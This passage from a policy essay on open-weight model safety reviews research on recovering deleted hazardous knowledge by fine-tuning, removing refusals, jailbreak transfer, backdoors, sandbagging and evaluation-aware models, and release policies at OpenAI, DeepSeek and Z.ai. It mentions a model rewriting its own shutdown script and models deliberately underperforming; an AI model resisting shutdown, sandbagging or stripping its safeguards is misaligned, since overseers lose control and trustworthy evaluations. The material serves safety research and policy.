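However, the inequality compares the best possible attacks, and testers can only try the attacks they know. A clumsy change to the weights may do less harm than a clever prompt, so a low score is reassuring only if the tampering was done well. Too much tampering also spoils the test, because with enough training data a tamperer could teach the model a dangerous subject from scratch, and testers would learn little about what the original model knew.

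### Bringing back deleted biology

Che and colleagues tried this approach on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used eight methods to remove its knowledge of hazardous biology and saved eight versions of the model from each. They also included a version published by TAR's developers, for a total of 65 models. They then tried to bring the knowledge back and measured the results by the models' scores on WMDP-Bio.

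Five of the attacks changed only the prompt. Three searched automatically for effective strings of text, one had another language model write and improve the added text, and one used a handwritten prompt. The other six attacks tampered with the model itself. Two shifted its activations, one deleted some of its weights, and three fine-tuned it on biology papers or unrelated text.

The table shows the best version from each removal method. The last column gives the results of a conversation test, which show whether the removal damaged the model.

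| Removal method | WMDP-Bio before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Conversation (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| GradDiff | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 7.1 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
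| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 7.8 |

Tampering raised the circuit-broken model's score from 26% to 66%, almost as high as the original model's. Prompts alone raised it only to 28%, so someone who tested only with prompts might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Only TAR resisted tampering, but its model's output was often not fluent.

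Reversing the removal took very little training. Che and colleagues state a maximum of 16 steps, although their list of settings also includes runs of 25 and 50. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 passages of non-hazardous biology raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. One step is very unlikely to have taught the model that much, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

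### How well does one attack predict another?

On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of the five prompt attacks. The UK AI Security Institute also contributed a prompt attack that most of the researchers couldn't see, and fine-tuning did at least as well as that attack on 60 of the models. So fine-tuning usually gave a cautious estimate of what prompt attacks could recover, but not a guaranteed upper bound. On the original Llama, which had nothing to recover, the best prompt attack beat the best tampering attack by 75% to 71%.

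Models that revealed more knowledge when the researchers shifted their activations, deleted weights or fine-tuned them on unrelated text also tended to reveal more in response to prompts. The correlations were weaker with the private attack, but they held for deleting weights and for unrelated fine-tuning. Che and colleagues then used the results of four attacks at a time to predict how well the best prompt attack would work. The correlation between prediction and result was 0.77 when all four were prompt attacks and 0.83 when tampering attacks could be among them. Tampering results didn't consistently help to predict how well the average prompt attack would work.

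A developer choosing between versions of a model could reasonably use such results to guess which would hold up worst against new prompts. But 64 out of 65 does not mean there is a 98% chance that the bound holds for some other model. All 65 models came from the same small Llama, and most were snapshots from the same few training runs, so they provide much less evidence than 65 unrelated models would.

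The pattern was also weaker in other settings. Tampering results on WMDP-Bio were a poor guide to how the models would do on a different biology test from the UK institute. Che and colleagues also tested nine models for refusals instead of knowledge, and found no clear correlation between the results of tampering and those of the five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning still worked better than the best of those attacks on eight of the nine models, and the exception was a model trained to comply with everything.

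The bound failed against Cascade, a commercial attack that uses a conversation of several turns. The tampering tests used only single questions, so the tamperer couldn't continue the conversation as an ordinary user can. To get a proper upper bound, a tester would have to combine the tampering with long conversations and the best known prompts.

### Training while the activations are disturbed

If tampering reveals weaknesses that prompts can exploit, training a model to withstand tampering might also protect it against prompts. Latent adversarial training does this with activations. For each harmful request x, the training program first looks for the small disturbance δ that makes a harmful answer y_bad most likely, and then adjusts the weights θ so that the model gives a safe answer y_good in spite of it:

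δ* = argmin_{|δ| ≤ ε} L(h + δ, y_bad)

min_θ L(h + δ*, y_good)

Here h is the model's activations on the request, L is the error in predicting the given answer, and ε limits the size of the disturbance. The hope is that one disturbance can stand in for many prompts, because prompts also work by changing the activations.

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B while disturbing four of its layers at once, along with the lists of numbers that represent the input tokens. The table shows how often four attacks succeeded after this training.

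| Attack | Original model | Ordinary refusal training | With disturbed activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Prompts rewritten by another model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Strings found with gradients | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| The same, with many examples of compliance | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The training took about nine times as much computation as ordinary refusal training, while an earlier method that searches for adversarial prompts during training took more than 6,000 times as much. The researchers could still get round the refusals by hand, for example by presenting a dangerous question as history homework.

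Latent adversarial training also removed backdoors from five models without knowledge of the trigger. In one model, the harmlessness score with the trigger present rose from −12.9 to only −8.7 with ordinary training, but to 2.7 when the training also disturbed the activations. The researchers did have to know roughly what the backdoor did, and a company that didn't suspect a backdoor wouldn't know this.

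Latent adversarial training helped less with deleted knowledge. Sheshadri and colleagues attacked models by training them repeatedly on the same two examples of the forbidden text. This recovered 74.7% of the score lost to ordinary removal methods, and 59.9% when latent adversarial training had been added. In a later test by Che and colleagues, adding it to RMU didn't help. The combined model scored higher on the forbidden knowledge than plain RMU did, both under prompt attacks and after tampering. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the method is hard to tune, and they tested it only on models with fewer than 10 billion weights.

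Latent adversarial training may even make a model easier to attack for someone who downloads it. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) found that the training concentrates refusal in fewer directions. The resulting model resisted deletion of refusal directions taken from other models, but it was more vulnerable than conventionally trained models when the attacker computed the direction from the model itself. Attackers can do that only with an open model, so the method seems better suited to closed models.

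Researchers are still trying to make such training more efficient and effective. In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) give more weight to the hardest adversarial examples. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) proposes a lighter form of latent adversarial training.

### Drawing out abilities that a model doesn't show

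Tampering can also help a developer measure what a model can do. A model may score below its real ability because it refuses the questions, or because it deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging.

Developers avoid refusals in testing by using a helpful-only version of the model. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 fell well short of the ability needed to run an online influence campaign by itself, while the finished model refused to try. Testing only the finished model would not have shown what it could do if somebody got past the refusals. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 also reports using a helpful-only version for some tests related to chemical and biological weapons, because the normal version tends to refuse them.

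Sandbagging is harder to rule out. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had another model read 800 transcripts from tests of dangerous abilities, and that model found no clear signs of deliberate failure. But such a check covers only what the tested model writes, and Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) showed in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a model's writing can be misleading.

In that experiment, by the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, one team prepared five versions of Llama-3.3-70B and trained two of them to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had to find the sandbagging models. After 160 hours without training the models, it had classified only one of the five correctly and had wrongly flagged all three normal models. The sandbagging models were hard to spot because they imitated the answers of a weaker model.

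Fine-tuning on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored the sandbagging models' full performance. It also improved some of the models that weren't sandbagging, so the second team still classified only two of the five correctly. Misclassification matters less to a developer measuring a model's capability, because the developer can use the higher score whether or not the model was sandbagging. Training on answers from a different test didn't work, so the developer has to know which ability to look for.

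A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Hua et al. (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to write code differently in tests, then steered its activations so that it wrote as it would in ordinary use. Anthropic similarly suppressed activations associated with being tested in an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which then cooperated with misuse somewhat more often. The effects on deception and power-seeking were small. A user can't steer Claude's activations, but a request that looks like ordinary work might have a similar effect.

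### When weak tampering gives false comfort

A tampering test can miss an ability because the tester made the wrong change. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, show how narrowly this can happen. They edited the activations of password-locked models with

h' = h − (hᵀv)v + t v

where v is a direction that separates honest answers from sandbagging ones. The edit removes whatever part of h lies along v and replaces it with the value t.

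In one small model, the value along v was about −28 during sandbagging and 68 during honest answers. Setting it to 68 recovered nearly all of the lost performance, but setting it to zero, which is 29% of the way, recovered only 26%. The model's score stayed low until the edit raised the value to roughly 31, about 61% of the way, and then rose sharply.

An earlier study had concluded that steering doesn't reveal hidden abilities in password-locked models. Le and colleagues' edit recovered 94% to 101% of the lost performance on eleven such models, about as much as fine-tuning did. Adding random noise to the weights failed on all eleven, although *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) describes earlier work in which noise did reveal hidden abilities. The edit also failed on a circuit-broken model.

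Testers can reduce this risk by first trying their methods on models whose hidden abilities they know, and by using several methods. These should include fine-tuning, which *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) calls the most widely adopted approach. But success on password-locked models doesn't guarantee success elsewhere. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model that sandbags for its own reasons might be harder to expose than one trained to respond to a password.

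### Should a closed model have to pass?

A closed model can fail a tampering test and still be safe for the public to use. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, so any test of the weights would give the same results for both. But Anthropic offers Fable 5.1 to everyone, with filters that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity, and limits direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted users.

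A developer therefore shouldn't use a tampering test alone to decide whether to release a closed model. The result is more useful for deciding how strong the filters and access controls need to be. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and it released Fable 5.1 with biological safeguards. If tests had shown that the model lacked this ability, the safeguards would have mattered less. Unnecessary filters are worth avoiding because they can block harmless requests, as Anthropic acknowledges Fable 5.1's cyber filters sometimes do.

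The developer also has to test the complete service, because some problems can't be found in the model's weights. For example, when one of Fable 5.1's filters is triggered, the service can hand the conversation to another Claude model. Anthropic found that this made behaviour slightly worse in several respects, because the other model was less well aligned.

If attackers have only prompts, a better output filter protects against many attacks without changing the model, and it avoids the loss of general knowledge that Sheshadri and colleagues measured. That is a good reason to work on filters rather than put most of a safety budget into latent adversarial training, but a weaker reason to skip tampering tests, which can be short. In Che and colleagues' experiments, a fine-tuning attack took at most a few dozen training steps, while one of the prompt searches ran the model at least 5,120 times.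 Filters can also fail, as they did for Anthropic's contractors, and the developer then needs to know what the model will do without them.

### Prompts that carry over from open models

Prompts that attackers develop with an open model's gradients sometimes work on closed models too. Angell, Brinkmann and He studied when this happens in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025). They ran 10,329 adversarial prompts on 20 open models and compared all 380 ordered pairs of models.

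A prompt was more likely to carry over to a second model if it worked reliably on the first and the two models had similar activations. The researchers measured similarity by running harmless prompts through both models and checking whether prompts with similar activations in one also had similar activations in the other. When two models were very similar, success on one was always a good predictor of success on the other. Training one model to imitate another's harmless answers made them more similar and helped prompts carry over. The experiments used only open models, but customers of a closed model also get plenty of harmless answers, which they could use for the same kind of training.

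Recent results suggest that transfer to closed models is possible but unreliable. *TAO-Attack* (2026) developed a prompt on a small open model. The prompt worked on 82% of harmful requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but had low success on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models, and all four models are now old. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trained attacks against particular open models, and these also didn't transfer easily to leading models. These figures count only prompts that worked unchanged, but an attacker could use a partial success as a starting point.

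Making open models tamper-resistant wouldn't prevent this, because the attacker reads the open model's internals without changing them. The closed model's developer is better placed to respond, because it can run the same gradient searches on its own weights. These should find stronger prompts than an attacker could find on a substitute, and the developer can then train the model or its filters against those prompts. Transfer might also help with detection. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) investigates whether a service could try each prompt on a small model first and treat a harmful answer as a warning.

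## How should the prospect of tampering enter a decision to release weights?

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer rely on filters or withdraw the model, so it has to judge the model by what other people could turn it into. A careful decision would go through five steps:

1. Measure the model's dangerous abilities with every external safeguard switched off.
2. Measure them again after the kind of tampering that real attackers could manage.
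3. Compare the result with what people can already do using existing models and tools. The difference is the marginal risk of the release.
4. Weigh that risk against what defenders, researchers and ordinary users would gain.
5. Publish the weights, widen access in stages, or keep the model closed.

Developers usually don't test their models against tampering, or at least don't report doing so. Casper and colleagues note that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models contain no such tests.

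### An example with three scores

Suppose that a new model scores 20 out of 100 on a dangerous task with its safeguards on and 60 with them off. The best model that anyone can already download scores 55. Let S be the new model's score with safeguards, A its score without them, and B the score of the best downloadable model. An attacker's gain from the release is

max(0, S − B) = max(0, 20 − 55) = 0 if the safeguards hold

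max(0, A − B) = max(0, 60 − 55) = 5 if somebody removes them

The answer therefore depends on what it costs to remove the safeguards, and on how many people have to pay.

| Cost of removing the safeguards | Who ends up with the 60-point model |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because they are all external | Everyone who downloads it |
| $4,400, as with GLM-5.3's refusals | Everyone, once one person uploads an edited copy |
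| $5 million | A few rich groups, unless one of them publishes its copy |
| More than training a 60-point model from scratch | Only people who could have built one anyway |

Safeguards are cheap to remove today, so a developer should plan for the released model to score 60. Safeguards that cost millions to remove would change the decision, but in this example they could prevent a gain of only five points, because a model that scores 55 is already public. If the best downloadable model scored 20, the same safeguards would prevent a gain of 40 points, so tamper resistance matters most when a model scores far above the other open ones.

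Whether a five-point difference matters depends on the score at which novices begin to succeed at the real task. If that score is about 58, the release lets them do something they couldn't do with the old model, but if it is 30, they could already do it. A developer can't tell which is true from the scores alone, and needs some evidence of how they relate to harm.

The developer also has to measure both models the same way. If the old model scored 55 with its refusals on, it might score 65 with them removed, in which case the new model would add nothing.

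### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI tested tampered copies of gpt-oss-120b before it released the model in August 2025. For these tests, Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. Such an attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could train gpt-oss a good deal further. The researchers then did this training themselves, using the reinforcement-learning software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

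They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it could still answer difficult science questions. For biology, they trained it to search the web while it worked on specialised problems. Some of these were laboratory protocols into which o3, a closed OpenAI model, had inserted mistakes. For hacking, they trained it on "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed system. They kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test.

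On a biology test that asks for long written answers, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the tampered model scored higher than human experts. A developer that tested only the released version would have learned almost nothing about the model's ability to answer such questions.

The table compares the tampered gpt-oss with o3 and with three open-weight models of the time: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

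| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | One point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Questions about protocols (ProtocolQA) | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long written answers | Lower | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting | Lower | Clearly higher |
| Four tests with the non-profit SecureBio, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 |

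The tampered model was also worse than o3 at hacking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the "High" level of its safety framework in both fields, so the tampered gpt-oss appeared to be below it too. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological ability already available, and this conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The researchers fine-tuned only gpt-oss, so the comparison with the other three open models was uneven. An attacker could have improved those models as well, so the tests probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. Overestimating this is the safer error for a company deciding whether to release a model.

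The comparison with o3 is less reassuring. OpenAI defines "High" in biology as giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats, and no written test measures that directly. By then, OpenAI was already treating another of its models, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology. It is hard to know how far o3 was below the "High" threshold, and therefore how much room for error OpenAI had.

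The tests also reflect the methods of 2025. Someone who tampers with gpt-oss in 2028 will probably have better training methods and data. But they will probably also have better open models to choose from, which makes gpt-oss less important.

Few developers could copy the whole exercise, but any company that can train a leading model can afford to remove the model's refusals and test the result. Someone who downloads the weights is likely to remove the refusals at the very least.

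### Has any other developer done this?

Casper and colleagues wrote in 2026 that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. This may no longer be true, since companies have published many open models since then and a technical report for one of them could include such a test. But the news coverage of the precautions that Z.ai and DeepSeek announced in the second half of 2026 doesn't mention any adversarial fine-tuning tests.

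The most informative tests of GLM-5.3 came from Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai. Anthropic published its results with the edited model a month after Z.ai released the weights, too late to affect the release decision.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of how it will decide which weights to release. The file had disappeared from the company's website by the next day, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), which relied on copies other people had saved. It is unclear whether DeepSeek has withdrawn the policy or only the document.

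DeepSeek plans to approve a model's online service and the release of its weights separately, so a model may be approved for one but not the other. Staff assess each model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Each model gets a separate tier in each area, because a model that is mediocre overall could still be the best available at something dangerous. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) describes the tiers in detail.

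| Tier | Ability in the area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to that model, but below the leading closed models | An analysis against "red lines", safeguards, tests without guardrails, consideration of a staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and the committee's approval |

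DeepSeek's red lines are levels of risk it won't accept. It bases them on a framework by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In setting them, it considers where the model will run, who might misuse it and what it would enable them to do. If the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, as 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports.

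The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management and its security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee can invite outside experts but doesn't have to, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. The people who evaluate a model must be independent of those who manage its release. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) points out that the company relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and has not promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin. Outsiders would therefore learn that an L3 model had passed, but they might not learn by how much.

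The policy apparently doesn't require adversarial fine-tuning. In the test without guardrails, according to *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026), staff switch off the service-layer protections and rerun the evaluations. This removes the filters but leaves the refusal behavior trained into the weights. No published account of the policy mentions removing that behavior or training the model as an attacker would.

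This could put a model in the wrong tier. Suppose the model in the earlier example scores 20 with all its safeguards, 35 with the filters off, and 60 once somebody has also removed its refusals. DeepSeek's test might give 35. That is below the best open model's 55, so DeepSeek would place the new model in L1 and could publish it without a red-line analysis. Removing its refusals, for a few thousand dollars, would then raise its score to 60 and make it an L2 model.

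DeepSeek's staff might avoid this mistake. Under the policy, they must measure a model's abilities separately from its tendency to use them, and a thorough measurement of ability would have to get past the model's refusals. For L2 models, they must also give priority to safeguards that still work after release, which would favour, for example, careful filtering of the training data over another layer of refusals. But the policy seems to let them choose the method in both cases.

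Testing with the filters off is still better than testing only the online service. DeepSeek asked Concordia AI to evaluate a version of its V4-Pro model, and Concordia published the results on 25 November. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* reports that the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them.

### How small steps add up

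A purely relative rule has a weakness that better testing can't fix. Suppose that every developer may publish a model if it scores no more than five points above the best one already available. The best open model starts at 55. After n releases that each use the full allowance, it scores

55 + 5n

Seven releases bring the score to 90. If several companies together publish one such model every two months, this takes 14 months. Each company can truthfully report that its own release made little difference, although the seven releases together raised the score by 35 points.

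One careless company can also change the result for all the others. If it publishes a model that scores 80, a rival can correctly say that its own 78-point model adds no marginal risk to what is already public. But holding back a dangerous model doesn't lower the reference score, so the standard can only loosen.

A fixed starting point would prevent this. Governments or developers could agree to compare every release with the models available on a particular date, and allow a total rise of only ten points until defences improve. An absolute limit, such as a level of ability that no downloadable model may reach, would also work. Both are harder to set than a relative rule, because somebody has to decide how much danger is acceptable.

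DeepSeek's policy partly guards against risk building up through a series of small steps. Staff have to record each release's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal contribution, and the red lines are supposed to be absolute. L1 models are by definition weaker than the best open model, so they can't raise the reference score. L2 models can raise it, but only after a red-line analysis.

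The top tier, L3, is defined relative to the best closed models, so a model can drop out of it without becoming any less dangerous. If a DeepSeek model equals the best closed models in January, it belongs in L3, and DeepSeek can't publish its weights without a documented safety margin. If the closed models have improved by June, the same model belongs in L2. The red-line analysis would still apply, but the explicit requirement for a safety margin would not.

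### How far behind are open models?

How quickly a model would drop out of the top tier depends on the gap between open and closed models. Researchers usually express this gap as the number of months between the release of an open model and the release of a closed model that performed about as well.

| Source of the estimate | Subject | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Various tasks | 5 to 22 months |
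| Research cited by Casper and colleagues | General ability | 6 to 12 months |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI), models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, models from 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |

The Epoch AI figure comes from *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. The estimates differ partly because the gap has narrowed and partly because they cover different abilities.

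Even within hacking, how far open-weight models lag depends on the test. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. On the short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI places less weight on the network attacks because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks the skill to hack the next machine or because it loses track of a long plan.

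The estimated gap also depends on the choice of closed model. Anthropic's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview implies a gap of four to five months, while CAISI's comparison with the best American scores put GLM-5.3 well behind. Companies also release new models only every few months, so the method can easily be wrong by a month or two.

AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it did little to get the best performance out of them. An attacker who fine-tunes a downloaded model may therefore be closer to the frontier than these figures suggest.

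None of these estimates measures what criminals can get in practice, because they leave out the filters and account bans on closed models. When an open model matches a closed model from six months earlier, many attackers may gain that level of ability for the first time. A developer that uses closed models as its baseline should therefore measure what an attacker could get from them with the safeguards on. Wallace and colleagues instead used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, as an upper limit on what a clever attacker might get from the closed model.

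The comparison should also include price, because an open model that is no better than existing ones could still add risk if it is much cheaper to run. One long run of AISI's network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the same money.

### What would defenders and researchers gain?

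Open weights benefit people who mean no harm. AISI points out that these users can run a downloaded model privately and adapt it to their work, and that the provider can't change or withdraw it. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, is possible only with the weights. Almost all the experiments on tamper resistance described earlier used open models.

A developer should measure these benefits against the same baseline as the risks. If a 55-point model is already available, researchers can study that one, so the new release helps them only with work they can't do on the old one. Counting every benefit of open weights but only five points of risk would be inconsistent.

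Some of the benefits also don't require publishing the weights. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it invited open-source maintainers to have a GLM model scan their code for bugs. Z.ai could run that programme just as well with a closed model. A hospital that can't send patient records to an outside company does need a model it can run itself, but that model may not need to be unusually good at hacking.

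### What did Z.ai's two-week delay achieve?

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks after announcing the model. During that time it planned to test and strengthen the safety controls, while selected security partners used the model in controlled environments. Axios reported that the company acknowledged it could not control how people changed or used the model after release.

There is little evidence that the delay made the released model harder to misuse. A simple cover story still got past its refusals in most of Anthropic's attempts, and modified copies were online within days. The model may have been even more compliant before the two weeks of safety work, but Z.ai would have to publish results from before and after to show that.

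The delay did give the security partners a head start, which could have been useful if they found and repaired flaws in widely used software. Z.ai said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, but that figure can't be credited to the delay, because Z.ai gave it on the day it announced the delay and it covered other GLM models too. Open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in AISI's tests, so a two-week delay would have extended the time to prepare by only about a tenth.

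A delay is more useful if the developer decides beforehand what test results would make it cancel or postpone the release. Otherwise it may release the weights on the planned day whatever the tests find.

### Other ways to release a model in stages

Casper and colleagues describe several steps a developer can take before releasing a model's weights, while the decision is still reversible. The developer can begin with a small group of testers, then offer the model through its own service, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming happens. It could also offer fine-tuning first and leave customers' training data unrestricted, so that attackers have no reason to disguise their data and the developer can see what people would do with the weights. But an attacker could wait for the weights to be released, so a trial without incidents doesn't prove that the release will be safe.

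Another method runs some of the model's layers on the user's computer and the rest on the developer's server. The user can't run the model without the server, so the developer can cut off access. But the two machines have to exchange data for every token, which slows the model down, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct the layers on the server. Casper and colleagues say the overhead for a large model is not well understood.

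A developer could also lock a model to particular secure hardware, or encrypt it so that it works only on inputs the developer has processed. Many users would not have access to that hardware, and existing encryption methods can handle only models with tens of millions of weights, a tiny fraction of the size of the leading open models.

### The open letter and Amodei's reply

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower price. The Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies accused of "distillation" (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging the government not to restrict open weights. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight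 AI ban* reports that Google and OpenAI signed after first abstaining, but Anthropic did not. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to protect its business.

Amodei replied on 27 July in a post published by Anthropic. He said the company had never advocated a ban, and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would do little for safety, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks. He proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, tighter controls on chips, and a crackdown on large-scale distillation.

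Amodei agreed with the letter that open weights widen access, can strengthen competition and give customers more control. He rejected its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and help defenders more than attackers.

The letter's argument about safeguards is reasonable, since researchers outside the large companies could hardly study tampering without open models. But those researchers have learned most of what they know from small, fairly harmless models, so the argument is a weak reason to publish the most capable model available.

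Whether open models help defenders more than attackers probably depends on the kind of attack. A software company can sometimes repair a flaw within days of learning about it, and an open model may help it find the flaw before attackers do. Amodei gives the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years even if all goes well. This difference is a good reason to assess each field separately, as DeepSeek plans to do.

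Both sides had money at stake, because Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. This doesn't make either argument wrong, but it is a reason to prefer test results to general claims about openness.

Amodei proposes testing whether open models pose extra risk and whether developers can reduce it, but he doesn't specify that testers should tamper with the models first. Without that step, an open model whose refusals are easy to remove could pass. He also says the tests would have to be global to be effective, which requires China's cooperation. He thinks China may cooperate on biological weapons, because preventing them is in its interest too.

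### Tiered release and the fear of concentrated power

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue that a model's openness should depend on its risks. Developers would publish weights only when there was credible evidence that they could effectively reduce those risks. Özcan and colleagues point out that among the most downloaded open models, some are about 400 times larger than others, so one rule for all of them makes little sense.

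Their condition is easy to meet for a small model with no unusual abilities. But it would rule out almost any open release today of a model that could seriously help with a biological weapon, because attackers can remove refusals cheaply. The developer would have to show that the weights lacked the ability to help. A cautious company also achieves less if another publishes a similar model with minimal testing, which Özcan and colleagues say can easily happen without common standards.

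Other people worry more about who controls AI than about who misuses it. Casper and colleagues list the decentralisation of power among the benefits of open weights. A company that can cut off a criminal can also cut off a competitor, a journalist or a foreign government, and those excluded may have no alternative. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's concern about a secretly loyal model also applies here. If a few companies owned every capable model, one disloyal executive could affect a great many users, and outsiders would have no independent model to use.

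Staged release doesn't remove this problem, because somebody has to choose the trusted partners. A developer could let an independent body choose them, or publish its criteria and allow appeals, but the partners would still depend on the permission of whoever chooses them.

Open weights spread power only to a limited extent. Running GLM-5.2 takes a server with several data-centre processors, and large companies and governments, which can download the same weights, have far more of these processors than anyone else. Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build a more powerful model than any in the United States and use it for war and repression. Publishing other models' weights would not necessarily prevent this, because such a government could keep its own model secret.

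The fear of concentrated power is a strong reason to keep good general-purpose models available for download. It is a much weaker reason to publish detailed knowledge of how to make a pathogen, which few people need to stay independent of AI companies. If developers can learn to remove such knowledge cleanly, for example with the deletable modules that Roland and colleagues tested, they could publish the rest of the model. This would work less well for hacking, which is hard to separate from the programming skills that people need for that independence.

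## Which rules reach each of these actors?

Most AI rules apply to the companies that develop models. The European Union's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, and since August 2026 regulators can fine companies that break it. The United States has no comparable federal law, only state laws, voluntary promises and bills. China regulates companies that offer AI services to its public but lets developers publish weights. In all three places, a person who downloads a model and removes its refusals has few duties beyond ordinary criminal law.

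| Actor | Binding in December 2026 | Voluntary | Proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that publishes weights | The AI Act; California's law, for the largest models | The EU's Code of Practice; the White House accord | A US safety board and daily fines |
| Modifier | The AI Act, but only after very heavy retraining | – | A Pentagon ban on models derived from certain Chinese ones |
| Fine-tuning service | The developer's duties, if it tunes its own model | Customer checks | – |
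| Host | China's rules for public AI services; elsewhere mainly contract and consumer law | Attestation and outside tests | – |
| Insider or thief | Criminal law; the developer's duty to protect its weights | Internal controls under the accord | – |

### Developers in Europe

The AI Act's basic duties for a general-purpose model are mostly paperwork. The developer has to keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of open models can skip the first two. To qualify, they must publish the weights and architecture under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model, and they must not charge for it.

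A developer loses this exemption if its model poses "systemic risk", which means that the model's abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must then test the model (including with adversarial attacks), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that number is

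operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

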